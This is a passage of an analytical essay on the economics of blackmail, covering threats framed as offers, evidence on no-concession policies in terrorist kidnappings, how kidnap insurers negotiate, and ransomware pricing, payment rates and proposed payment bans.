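### Threats disguised as offers

Any test for blackmail that depends on what the blackmailer would do anyway gives him a reason to change what he would do, most directly by acquiring a taste for the harmful act. Most people would say that someone who loves blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 to leave yours alone is blackmailing you. But by Schelling's definition he is only giving a warning, because he would prefer to blow up the car. If the test is what he would do if you couldn't respond, he is offering you a service.

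The contributor who proposed that test replied that if the man took up his hobby because he expected people to pay him to stop, he wouldn't have taken it up against people who couldn't respond. The test should therefore apply to when he acquired the taste, much as a driver should ask whether a boulder fell or someone pushed it. But the victim usually sees only what the man wants now.

A blackmailer can also arrange for someone else to reward him. Suppose a newspaper agrees to pay him 30 for the photographs, and he tells the victim that he is only asking her to match the fee. If the newspaper's offer is real, her payment doesn't make blackmail more attractive, because he could have had the 30 without her. But if he cultivated a taste for the harm so that he could demand compensation for giving it up, the whole 30 is profit by his old standards, because he would have valued the cash and got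 nothing from the harm. She should therefore be more willing to match an outside offer than to compensate him for a pleasure, and she should check that the newspaper is independent of him.

A threat can also look like an offer when the harm is repeated. Like Nozick's slave owner, a gang that breaks a shop's windows every week can offer to skip a week for a fee, which would leave the shopkeeper better off than last week. Similarly, a highwayman can stop demanding half a merchant's silk and instead sell him safe passage, claiming influence over most of the bandits on the next twenty miles of road. He is selling a useful service if the bandits would be there without him, but he is still making a threat if they work for him.

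Ordinary businesses do milder versions of this. A company may tell a supplier that it will stop buying unless the price falls by 5%. If it has found a cheaper source, the supplier should be glad of the warning, but a company that is bluffing would say the same thing. A contributor to LessWrong gave the example of nineteenth-century railways that fitted third-class carriages with deliberately uncomfortable benches so that passengers would pay for second class. Nobody had to travel by train, and a third-class ticket was presumably still better than walking. But the railways had made one product worse so that they could charge people to avoid it, and people resent that much as they resent blackmail.

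## What kidnapping for ransom shows

A gang that seizes someone and asks the family for money is blackmailing them by any of the tests above, so kidnapping should provide evidence about all three policies. Most of the argument has been between governments that refuse to pay, which say that refusal discourages kidnappers, and their critics, who say that it gets hostages killed. Both could be true, so we need to know how many kidnappings refusal prevents and how many more of the remaining hostages die as a result.

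### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, studied terrorist kidnappings between 1978 and 2013. They sorted the hostages' home countries into three groups: the United States and Britain, which say they never pay; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The last two groups overlap, because eight of those ten countries belong to the EU.

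Brandt and colleagues use a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings in each period as random variation around an average rate. The rate can jump at dates estimated from the data, and it can depend on how well terrorists have done in negotiations. For 2001–2013, they estimate that success in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period, the estimates range from 26% to 57%.

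*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reports how often the kidnappers in the study won a concession from somebody.

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten reported payers | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for American hostages slightly more often than for hostages from the countries known for paying. Jenkins suggests that some of these concessions came from other governments and some from the Reagan administration's secret arms deals. Even after 2001, kidnappers holding an American won a concession about one time in nine.

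No group of countries in the study always refuses to make concessions. To a kidnapper, an American hostage looks more like a victim with a graded policy, except that nobody has checked whether the odds of a concession are low enough to deter him. If a concession is worth $2 million, a one in nine chance of getting it is worth more than $200,000, which is a lot of money in most places where terrorists take hostages.

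Brandt and colleagues credit the American and British policy with avoiding an 87% increase in kidnappings. This doesn't mean that kidnappings fell, only that there would have been more if the two countries had given in. If terrorists took ten Americans and Britons a year, the estimate implies that they would otherwise have taken almost nineteen. They warn that terrorists will keep seizing people from both countries for publicity and because of grievances.

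It is hard to be sure that the concessions caused the extra kidnappings. A group that gains territory can seize more people and hide hostages for longer, which helps it win concessions. Ransoms also buy guns and vehicles, so a group that has just received several million dollars can carry out more kidnappings even if it never thinks about which governments pay. That would still be a reason to refuse, but refusal would work by keeping the group poor rather than by deterring it.

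### What happens to the hostages

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups kidnapped abroad between 2001 and 2016. Their captors murdered 90 of them.

| Nationality | Taken hostage | Murdered | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
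| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

The differences are larger among hostages of jihadist groups, which freed 81% of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe, but none of the four Americans it held there returned home.

*Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), a report from the US military academy at West Point, found a similar pattern. Jihadists executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. They killed 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6% of theirs, though the British government's policy was the same in both cases. Jenkins thinks this may be partly because many of the other kidnappers wanted cash, which families and companies could provide.

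Jenkins also thinks that many Americans died because jihadists hated the United States and wanted revenge. That must be part of the reason, but Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists see France in much the same way and release far more of its citizens. Payment is the obvious difference, though France denies paying.

France also provides a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2010, a raid failed to free the aid worker Michel Germaneau, and his captors murdered him. President Sarkozy then promised fewer ransoms and more rescue attempts, though France still paid some ransoms. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after that raid, and five of those twelve, including Germaneau's, were connected with actual or threatened raids. So the rescue attempts may have contributed as much to the deaths as the refusal to pay.

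We can get a sense of the trade-off by combining the least favourable figures for payment with the least favourable for refusal. Suppose jihadists take 100 citizens of a country that pays, and kill 12 of them. If paying increases kidnappings by 87%, they would have taken only about 53 had the country refused. If they killed 47% of those, 25 would die. Refusal would therefore prevent nearly half of the kidnappings but double the number of deaths.

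Refusal would save hostages' lives overall only if the captors killed fewer than about 22% of them. That would mean refusal accounts for less than a third of the difference between 12% and 47%, with the rest due to hatred of America or something else. Nobody knows how much is due to each. The calculation also leaves out the people terrorists kill with weapons bought with ransom money. Jenkins notes that American policy used to aim at deterrence but now aims mainly at denying terrorists money and other support.

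The hostages of a country that refuses may also suffer because other countries pay. *Closing the Gap*, a paper by Anja Shortland and Tom Keatinge for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that terrorists abuse these hostages to put pressure on governments willing to negotiate. In that case refusal doesn't protect the hostage, because the kidnapper gains by carrying out his threat, like the blackmailer who published one person's photographs to frighten another.

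### Why the studies disagree about deterrence

New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It counted 225 American hostages, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. But these counts don't show how likely any given person was to be kidnapped. If twice as many Americans as French people worked in the places where kidnappers operate, an American there was about a fifth less likely to be taken than a French person. Jenkins suggests that Americans and Britons may top his own list simply because so many of them are abroad.

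Kidnappers may not choose hostages by nationality at all. Loertscher and Milton conclude that they often take whoever they happen to find. In some countries, criminal gangs seize anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists. A kidnapper who learns a hostage's nationality only after the capture can't avoid taking Americans, though he can treat them differently from then on. Americans are then in the same position as a few refusers among many people who usually pay.

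This could explain much of the disagreement. If a large ransom for a French hostage encourages kidnappers to take Westerners in general, kidnappings will rise after concessions, as Brandt and colleagues found, but comparing nationalities won't show much difference. Paying would then endanger all Westerners, and one country's refusal would do little to protect its own citizens. This is harder to reconcile with Brandt and colleagues' conclusion that America and Britain benefited from their own policy.

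There are also too few cases to show whether refusal prevents kidnappings. A database that Jenkins used lists 356 kidnappings of Americans by terrorists between 1970 and 2016, or about eight a year. If refusal prevented one in five, the total over five years would fall from 40 to 32. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two five-year periods more than a third of the time. The recorded total fell from 118 in the 1990s to 48 in the 2000s, although the declared American policy hadn't changed.

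Many of these kidnappers probably ignored the policy. Jenkins counts 18 kidnappings by remote tribal groups or individuals, and 118 by unknown perpetrators, most of whom seem to have been criminals seeking money from anyone who would pay. Others wanted publicity, or hostages to shield them from air strikes. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?*, a study of insurgent groups, notes that a vast number of kidnappings lead to no demand. All of these kidnappers belong to the unresponsive share u.

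Kidnappers who do keep track of government policy have good reason not to believe what governments announce. In 2013, the G8 countries pledged not to pay ransoms to terrorists. *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) reports that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards. In 2014, the United States released five Taliban prisoners in return for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. American officials distinguish a wartime prisoner exchange from a concession to terrorists, but kidnappers probably don't make that distinction.

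Some ransom deals may never become public. The group holding the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in Syria freed him in 2014 after Qatar negotiated with it. Everyone involved denied that Qatar had paid, but Qatar had reportedly helped to arrange ransoms for several Europeans. If someone did pay, a study based on the denials would count a concession as a successful refusal.

Public opinion can make it harder for a government to keep a pledge not to concede. Mertes and colleagues asked 301 Americans whether the government should never concede to terrorists, and the average answer was about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. In further studies, support for concessions rose when people learned what the concessions could achieve. A government may therefore have public support when it makes the pledge but lose that support once there is a hostage to save, much as in Lapan and Sandler's model.

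### Catching the kidnappers

Jenkins describes what happened when three South American countries tried different policies around 1970. In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil seized the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. Over the next 15 months, guerrillas also took the Japanese consul general and the German and Swiss ambassadors. They got 40 prisoners released for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. We would expect this if kidnappers were learning how much a threshold payer would give.

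Uruguay refused to release prisoners, but its guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often for publicity. Argentina's government refused too, so the guerrillas there turned to companies, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. One kidnapping could bring in a million dollars, which took Uruguay's guerrillas about thirty bank robberies to collect. Argentina's refusal may have protected its officials, but partly by shifting the kidnappings to companies.

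By the mid-1970s, kidnapping had declined in all three countries. Jenkins credits the often brutal suppression of the guerrilla groups. During the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping, for example, Brazil reportedly arrested 8,000 people.

In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon. Jenkins attributes this to the high chance of arrest and a long sentence. Suppose, in the units of the running example, that a kidnapper can collect 40 but the risk of prison is equivalent to an average loss of 50. Even if the family always pays, he is worse off by 10 on average, so the threshold rule doesn't attract kidnappers.

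Killing kidnappers seems to work less reliably. Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally didn't reduce later kidnappings, which they link to the dominance of religious fundamentalists among the terrorists. The risk of being killed may not do much to deter someone willing to die.

### Italy's frozen bank accounts

Italy tried to make it impossible for families to pay ransoms with a 1991 law that required prosecutors to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and close relatives. This resembles Schelling's idea of confining the relatives, except that the law restricted their access to money. If the freeze had held, families who wanted to pay would have become categorical refusers.

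But families could borrow from friends or use money they kept abroad. They could also say nothing to the police, who then had no chance of catching the kidnappers. A freeze can harm the hostage too. A kidnapper who thinks the family will eventually find the money may hold the hostage longer, and one who gives up on being paid may kill the hostage.

Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy, but it had already fallen far below its late-1970s peak. Italy had also lengthened sentences for kidnapping, and the 1991 law offered protection to criminals who informed on their partners. Either change could have reduced kidnapping without the freeze. The official figures would also have fallen if more families had kept kidnappings from the police, even if just as many took place. Jenkins says Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. The Italian case is therefore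 weak evidence for or against categorical refusal, because families could still pay and so much else changed.

### How insurers hold ransoms down

Most kidnappers want money, and most hostages' families or employers pay. Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, has studied how the two sides agree on a price. CIR Magazine's *Kidnap* (2020), a review of Shortland's book, reports that around 90% of hostages come back alive when the kidnappers demand a concession. It also cites a security consultancy's figure that 81% of kidnaps in 2016 lasted less than a week.

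Shortland explains in The Conversation why a family should never accept the first demand. The kidnappers don't know what the hostage is worth to the family, so they start with an enormous figure and watch the response. If the family offers a million dollars straight away, the kidnappers conclude that they can get much more and raise the price.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Risky Business* describes a Mexican family that immediately paid the ransom for a wealthy relative. The kidnappers returned him, collected the money, and promptly kidnapped him again. In other cases, kidnappers have treated a quickly accepted sum as only a down payment, or as the price of proof that the hostage was alive.

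A kidnapper releases the hostage when he expects the next increase in the offer to be worth less than the cost of waiting for it. The family can hasten the release by making each increase smaller than the last. Suppose it offers $10,000, then adds $5,000, $2,500 and $1,250 over the next three weeks. If holding the hostage costs the kidnapper $1,000 a week, he should settle at $18,750, because waiting another week would bring him only $625 more. If each increase were larger than the last, he would have good reason to keep waiting.

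The kidnapper also has to believe that the money is running out. According to *The Price of a Life*, a chapter by Shortland, convincing him is psychologically hard on families, who have to keep saying there is no more while he threatens the hostage. They may also come to suspect, wrongly in Shortland's view, that the professional negotiator advising them is putting money ahead of the hostage's safety.

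When a family pays too much, most of the cost falls on future victims and their insurers, according to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), also by Shortland. Somali pirates had hijacked a few ships a year for decades and released the crews for low six-figure sums. Then some negotiators offered more than a million dollars to get crews released faster, and piracy grew until it took an expensive military intervention to stop it. This is what we would expect if Shortland is right, though it would be difficult to separate the effect of the ransoms from everything else that was happening in Somalia.

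Insurers have more reason than families to think about the next kidnapping. About 20 competing firms issue or reinsure all kidnap insurance through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. They give customers immediate access to experienced negotiators, who check that the hostage is alive, advise on offers and arrange the delivery of the money. An insurer can't prove that a rival deliberately overpaid, since ransoms vary so much. But Lloyd's can exclude a firm that ignores the agreed procedures, and an excluded firm would struggle to price its policies without the information members share.

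Most kidnappings that these firms handle cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to settle. About 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappers come home safely, but they have advantages that the hostages of ISIS lack. The criminals want money, someone is willing to pay, and a kidnapper who kills hostages will find it harder to get a ransom for the next one.

### Comparing this practice with the three policies

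Under the threshold rule, a family should pay almost any ransom. Its expected loss from refusing is usually more than it can raise, so a kidnapper who understood this would take everything the family had. Professional negotiators aim for a far lower price, one that, in Shortland's words, "just about covers the costs" of the kidnapping and the negotiation. A kidnapper who has already spent that money may still accept, because even a small ransom is better than none.

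These negotiators don't follow categorical refusal either, since nearly all of their cases end in payment. They also don't decide at random whether to pay. But they try to bring the price down to roughly the threat cost c, which a victim with a graded policy can also safely pay every time. Slow bargaining, rather than the chance of refusal, takes away most of the kidnapper's profit.

The success of insured negotiations therefore supports a form of payment, though one that few families could manage alone. It doesn't show that randomized refusal would work, or that insurers have deterred as much kidnapping as they could. A ransom that only covers costs on average is still profitable for kidnappers with unusually low costs, and insurers can do good business as long as kidnappings are predictable and cheap to settle.

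### When the kidnappers are terrorists

The law keeps insurers out of most terrorist cases. RUSI's *Kidnap for Ransom*, for example, discusses a British bill to bar insurers from covering terrorist ransoms. Governments are left to negotiate, and Shortland thinks they do it badly. They have no obvious limit on what they can spend, they want the crisis to end quickly, and nobody makes them consider the next country's hostages. Ransoms in these cases can reach several million dollars.

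Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) points out that when a government or an uninsured family pays a large ransom, insurers have more trouble keeping other demands down. Threshold payers make negotiation harder in the same way for victims with a graded policy.

In the RUSI paper, Shortland and Keatinge say that a ban which only some governments obey raises ransoms. Governments that pay despite the ban negotiate in secret, which makes it harder to share what they learn about the kidnappers or to trace the money. A ban that every country enforced would end hostage-taking as a source of terrorist finance, though terrorists might still take hostages for propaganda. Shortland and Keatinge want such a ban eventually but think governments aren't ready to enforce one. For now, they would let private negotiators handle terrorist kidnappings, possibly with governments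 working together to monitor the ransoms and keep them low.

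## What ransomware shows about prices and payment bans

A ransomware gang may attack hundreds of organisations in a year and can try different prices on them, which few kidnappers can do. If blackmailers adjust their prices towards the most that victims will pay, the pattern should appear in ransomware demands. Many gangs now copy a victim's files, with or without encrypting them, and threaten to publish them.

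### One price for everybody

A gang that can't tell its victims apart has to ask them all for the same amount. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, show how the gang could find the most profitable amount by trial and error. Suppose 40% of victims pay $300, and each payment costs the gang $10 to handle. The gang makes an average of $116 per victim. If it raises the price to $350 and only 30% pay, the average falls to $102, so it should try a price below $300. If 35% pay $350, the average rises to $119, so it should try a higher price.

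A criminal's most profitable ransom can be one that nearly all victims refuse. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues asked 149 people at a University of Kent celebration day about losing their computer files. On average, they would have paid £276 to get the files back but wanted £547 in compensation for losing them. Using the compensation figures, which are probably closer to what the files were worth to their owners, the researchers estimated that a criminal would make the most money by demanding about £950. Only about one victim in ten would pay, but the criminal would average £99 per victim, compared with about £60 from a ransom of £150. These were hypothetical answers from a small sample, but they suggest some caution about payment rates, since a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a gang is asking too much.

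### Fitting the price to the victim

A gang would earn more by asking each victim for slightly less than the most she would pay. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues suggest that it could guess this amount from the number of files on her computer or the computer's age. They mention a strain of ransomware called Shade that spied on victims' finances to help set the ransom.

Gangs that target large organisations have gone much further. Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, describe attackers who spend days or weeks inside a network and study shareholders' reports and internal accounts before naming a price. An insurance policy would be just as useful to them if it showed how large a ransom the insurer would cover. In the paper's model, an attacker's estimate of what the data is worth to the victim is as likely to be too high as too low. Spending more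 on research makes the estimate more accurate but never exact.

Recent demands vary a lot with the victim. The average demand in the third quarter of 2026 was $602,400, according to Comparitech research cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). But one gang asked the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail for $12.3 million, and another asked the state of Berlin for $2.3 million. The contents of the stolen data matter as well as the victim's size. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a gang called Silent Ransom that collected unusually large sums from law firms by threatening to expose their clients' records. Coveware advises victims and negotiates with attackers for them, much as kidnap insurers' negotiators do.

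Gangs don't seem to set demands just under each victim's limit, however. If they did, nearly every victim with a limit above zero would pay. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) reports a median of $700,000 for demands that victims refused and $250,000 for cases that ended in payment. Haggling may explain part of the gap, if the $250,000 is what victims paid after a discount. Gangs also seem to overestimate how much many victims would pay, and some victims have good backups and wouldn't pay at any price. So demands follow ability to pay only loosely, and gangs know less about victims' limits than the argument against the threshold rule requires.

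### Whether to haggle

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues think gangs should avoid haggling. They use a standard model in which the two sides take turns making offers and each loses by waiting. If both value a dollar next week at 95 cents today, a victim who would pay up to $1,000 pays about $513. If the gang values it at 99.9 cents and the victim, who needs her files for work, values it at 90, she pays $991. A patient gang that knows her limit therefore loses very little by haggling.

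A gang that doesn't know the most a victim will pay will be tempted to offer a discount after she refuses. But other victims may hear about it and wait for a discount too. As long as the gang expects a steady supply of new victims, it would do better with a reputation for never lowering its price, just as Kreps and Wilson's victim builds one for refusing. In a test by the security company F-Secure, the gang behind Cerber refused to lower its price, while three others came down by 17%, 30% and 67% after a simple complaint that the price was too high. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues expected Cerber's approach to prevail.

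Targeted gangs mostly do negotiate. Ryan and colleagues explain that a small fixed ransom was not worth negotiating, but a gang that has spent weeks on one victim, and may have overestimated the most she would pay, has good reason to bargain. It still has to punish very low offers, or victims will make no other kind. In their model, a gang that demands d and is offered x walks away with probability 1 − (x/d)^m, where m measures how aggressive the gang is. If the victim offers 80% of the demand, a gang with m = 1 walks away one time in five, and a gang with m = 3 about half the time. A gang that is offered nothing keeps the decryption key, whereas Selten's kidnapper might spare the hostage even if the family offered nothing.

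### How many victims pay

Coveware, which is owned by the software company Veeam, has the longest series of payment rates. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* reports that the share of Coveware's cases ending in payment fell from about 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) gives a record low of 19% for the second quarter of 2026, and 15% where the attackers had only stolen data. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise in the third quarter. The table adds payment sizes from Coveware's other quarterly reports, including *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) and *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026).

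| Quarter | Share who paid | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | about $377,000 | about $140,000 |
| Q4 2025 | 20% | $592,000 | $325,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | $680,000 | $301,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $1,881,000 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | slightly above 19% | $1,025,000 | $400,000 |

Payment sizes fluctuate too much to show a clear trend. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment nearly tripled, largely because of the law firms, while the median halved.

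Each source of these figures covers a different group of victims. Coveware's figures cover organisations that hired an adviser, and Veeam warns that they aren't a representative sample. DCOD's figures come from the tracker Ransomnews, which recorded just under 9% of victims paying in the first eight months of 2026. It can count only victims whose decision became public, and those who pay have more reason to keep quiet. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT leaders in 17 countries, found that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid, close to its average for the previous four years. This figure leaves out victims whose data attackers stole but didn't encrypt.

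Chainalysis traced $820 million of cryptocurrency payments to ransomware gangs in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, and estimated that 28% of victims paid (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). The company keeps finding more payments after each report, so the 2025 total may eventually match or exceed the 2024 total.

Coveware's and Sophos' figures are easier to reconcile if payment has become rarer mainly for stolen data. A victim can test a decryption key at once but can't check that a criminal has deleted every copy of her files. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. The South African company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its data, but the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its website to extort them too. Silent Ransom's internal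 chats leaked in 2026, exposing several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

All of this raises r, the chance that the harm follows payment anyway, and so lowers the most that a victim should pay. She must also exclude from H any harm she will suffer whether or not she pays, such as having to notify regulators. Most of the recent refusals are therefore what we would expect from threshold payers who have learned that payment gets them very little. They don't show that companies have adopted categorical refusal, and many companies might pay again if a gang could credibly guarantee deletion.

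### Fewer payments and more attacks

The recorded number of ransomware attacks has so far gone up, even though payment rates have fallen. If gangs respond to what victims do, falling payment rates should eventually discourage them. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims on gangs' leak sites in the third quarter of 2026. Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, 61% more than a year earlier, though victims had confirmed only 247 of them.

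Leak sites mostly list victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same. But if gangs listed everyone who refused, the fall in the payment rate that Coveware reports, from 30% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, would have lengthened the lists by only about 9%. Chainalysis reports that they grew by 50%. Some gangs repost old victims or invent new ones, but attacks probably increased too.

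One likely reason is that attacking has become cheaper. Many gangs buy access to networks from specialists called initial access brokers, and the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Stealing data without encrypting it also takes less work, so one group can hit many victims at once, as a Nord Security researcher says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). The company also thinks police action had held attacks down in 2025. Payments per claimed victim fell by almost 40% that year, and gangs may have attacked more organisations to make up for it. There might have been even more attacks if victims had kept paying as before.

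It is hard to tell whether gangs have also raised their prices. Chainalysis found that the median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Gangs may have demanded more, but the median would also rise if victims who used to pay small ransoms had stopped paying.

The founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch told Chainalysis that ransomware gangs have turned to small and medium-sized businesses because they expect faster payment. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a split between cheap attacks on many mid-sized companies, with lower demands and an above-average payment rate, and expensive attacks on a few large ones. The number of gangs has also grown. Check Point counted 117 in the third quarter of 2026, 42 of which had never claimed a victim before. Victims have another reason not to pay a new gang, because it has no record of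 keeping promises and may not last long enough to need one.

### When a threat costs almost nothing

The gang Clop shows how few payments can keep an extortion scheme going. It finds or buys a flaw in software that many organisations use, steals data from as many as it can, and demands money from each. Coveware estimates how many victims paid in successive campaigns.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share who paid |
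|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | about 25% |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded |

The payment rate in Clop's MOVEit campaign was a tenth of the rate in its first campaign in 2021, but it still implies 50 to 75 payers, up from perhaps 25 or 30. Coveware saw nobody pay in the Cleo campaign, though it knows only about its own clients and others may have paid. Clop tried again with Oracle software in 2025. It may have expected a few large payments, or it may learn slowly.

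The flaw used in 2021 reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If Clop had paid $300,000 for the MOVEit flaw, it would have spent about $120 for each of 2,500 victims. With no execution cost, the acceptance bound is c/d, the attacker's cost per victim divided by the demand. If the demand is $500,000, victims can pay in at most about one case in 4,000 and still deter attackers, so a payment rate of 2.5% is about a hundred times too high.

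This leaves out the work of sorting the data and negotiating. Suppose a more ordinary attack costs the gang $20,000 and the demand is $600,000. A victim could pay at most one time in thirty without making such attacks profitable, so a graded policy would save her only about 3% of what she would lose by always refusing. She would also have to be sure that the attack hadn't cost the gang as little as $5,000. For most victims, the simpler policy of always refusing looks better.

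The expense and effort of carrying out a threat currently do little to deter ransomware gangs. A gang that has encrypted a victim's files can carry out its threat by leaving them encrypted, which is less work than helping the victim recover them. Publishing stolen data also takes little money or effort. After Stadler Rail and Berlin refused to pay, the gangs published large amounts of the victims' data.

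The police could change this by pursuing gangs harder when they carry out their threats. If publishing data or withholding a key added $200,000 to a gang's expected losses, the limit in the last example would rise from 3% to 27.5%, which is above Coveware's recent payment rates. If every attack added the same $200,000, whether or not the victim paid, the limit would be about 37%. Making all attacks riskier or more difficult therefore deters gangs more than punishing them only when they carry out their threats. It also doesn't tempt gangs to press victims harder for payment to avoid punishment.

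### Refusal by law

With a payment ban, a government requires victims to refuse every demand. On 3 December 2026, the British government announced that it would bar schools, hospitals, councils and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransomware demands. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) argues that criminals will lose interest in organisations that can't pay them.

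The government plans to include the ban in a National Security Bill but has given no timetable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that organisations that break the ban could face fines or other sanctions, and that the ban should also cover threats to publish stolen data. Other private companies could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours and disclose any payment.

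The best argument for a ban is that it makes victims take account of the harm their payments do to one another. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues note that when more people refuse to pay, the most profitable ransom falls and so do the criminals' profits. Organisations that know they can't pay may also prepare better. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, accepts this but doubts that a ban will stop attacks unless it is much broader.

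Her doubt seems justified if gangs choose victims by which networks are easy to enter. Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, reports that participants at a RUSI workshop raised this objection and noted that Britain has only a single-digit percentage of the world's victims. Suppose Britain's share is 5% and the ban covers a fifth of British victims. Even if all the covered victims obey, a gang that attacks at random loses about 1% of its income. A ban can have more effect if the gang finds out whom it has broken into before doing most of the work. It may then leave a British hospital alone and encrypt someone else's network. That protects the hospital, but partly by shifting attacks to organisations the ban doesn't cover.

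A ban also has to hold when refusal is very expensive. In 2023, attackers hit two American casino companies within days of each other. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million. The comparison is rough, because a company that pays still has to rebuild its systems, but managers remember it. A fine discourages payment in the same way as the proud victim's dislike of giving in, and a small one won't be enough. If refusing would cost a hospital 200, an expected fine of 30 leaves it willing to pay 170. A larger fine would come out of the budget for treating patients, so the government might hesitate to impose it. In Sophos' survey, state and local governments were the most likely of any sector to pay, at 72%, which suggests that a ban would most constrain the organizations most tempted to pay.

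Two American states already ban ransom payments by public bodies. North Carolina's law, adopted in 2021, forbids state agencies and local governments from paying attackers who have encrypted their data, or even communicating with them. The ban on communication rules out haggling, stalling for time and asking the attackers what they took. As passed, the law covers only demands for money to decrypt data, which leaves a gap now that many gangs steal data without encrypting it. Florida followed in 2022 with a law that forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand.

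DCOD credits legal bans in North Carolina and Britain with speeding up the move towards open refusal. The bans can't have been the main cause, since Coveware's payment rate had already fallen from 77% to 49% by 2021 and the British ban isn't yet in force. As with the kidnappings of Americans, a single state probably has too few cases to show whether a ban reduces attacks. If attacks fell from ten a year to seven after a ban, the drop could easily be chance, since a state averaging ten would have seven or fewer about one year in five. Britain's reporting rule could eventually provide better evidence, because it would count attacks on medium and large businesses whether or not they paid. Those counts would show whether gangs had moved on to businesses from the hospitals and councils.
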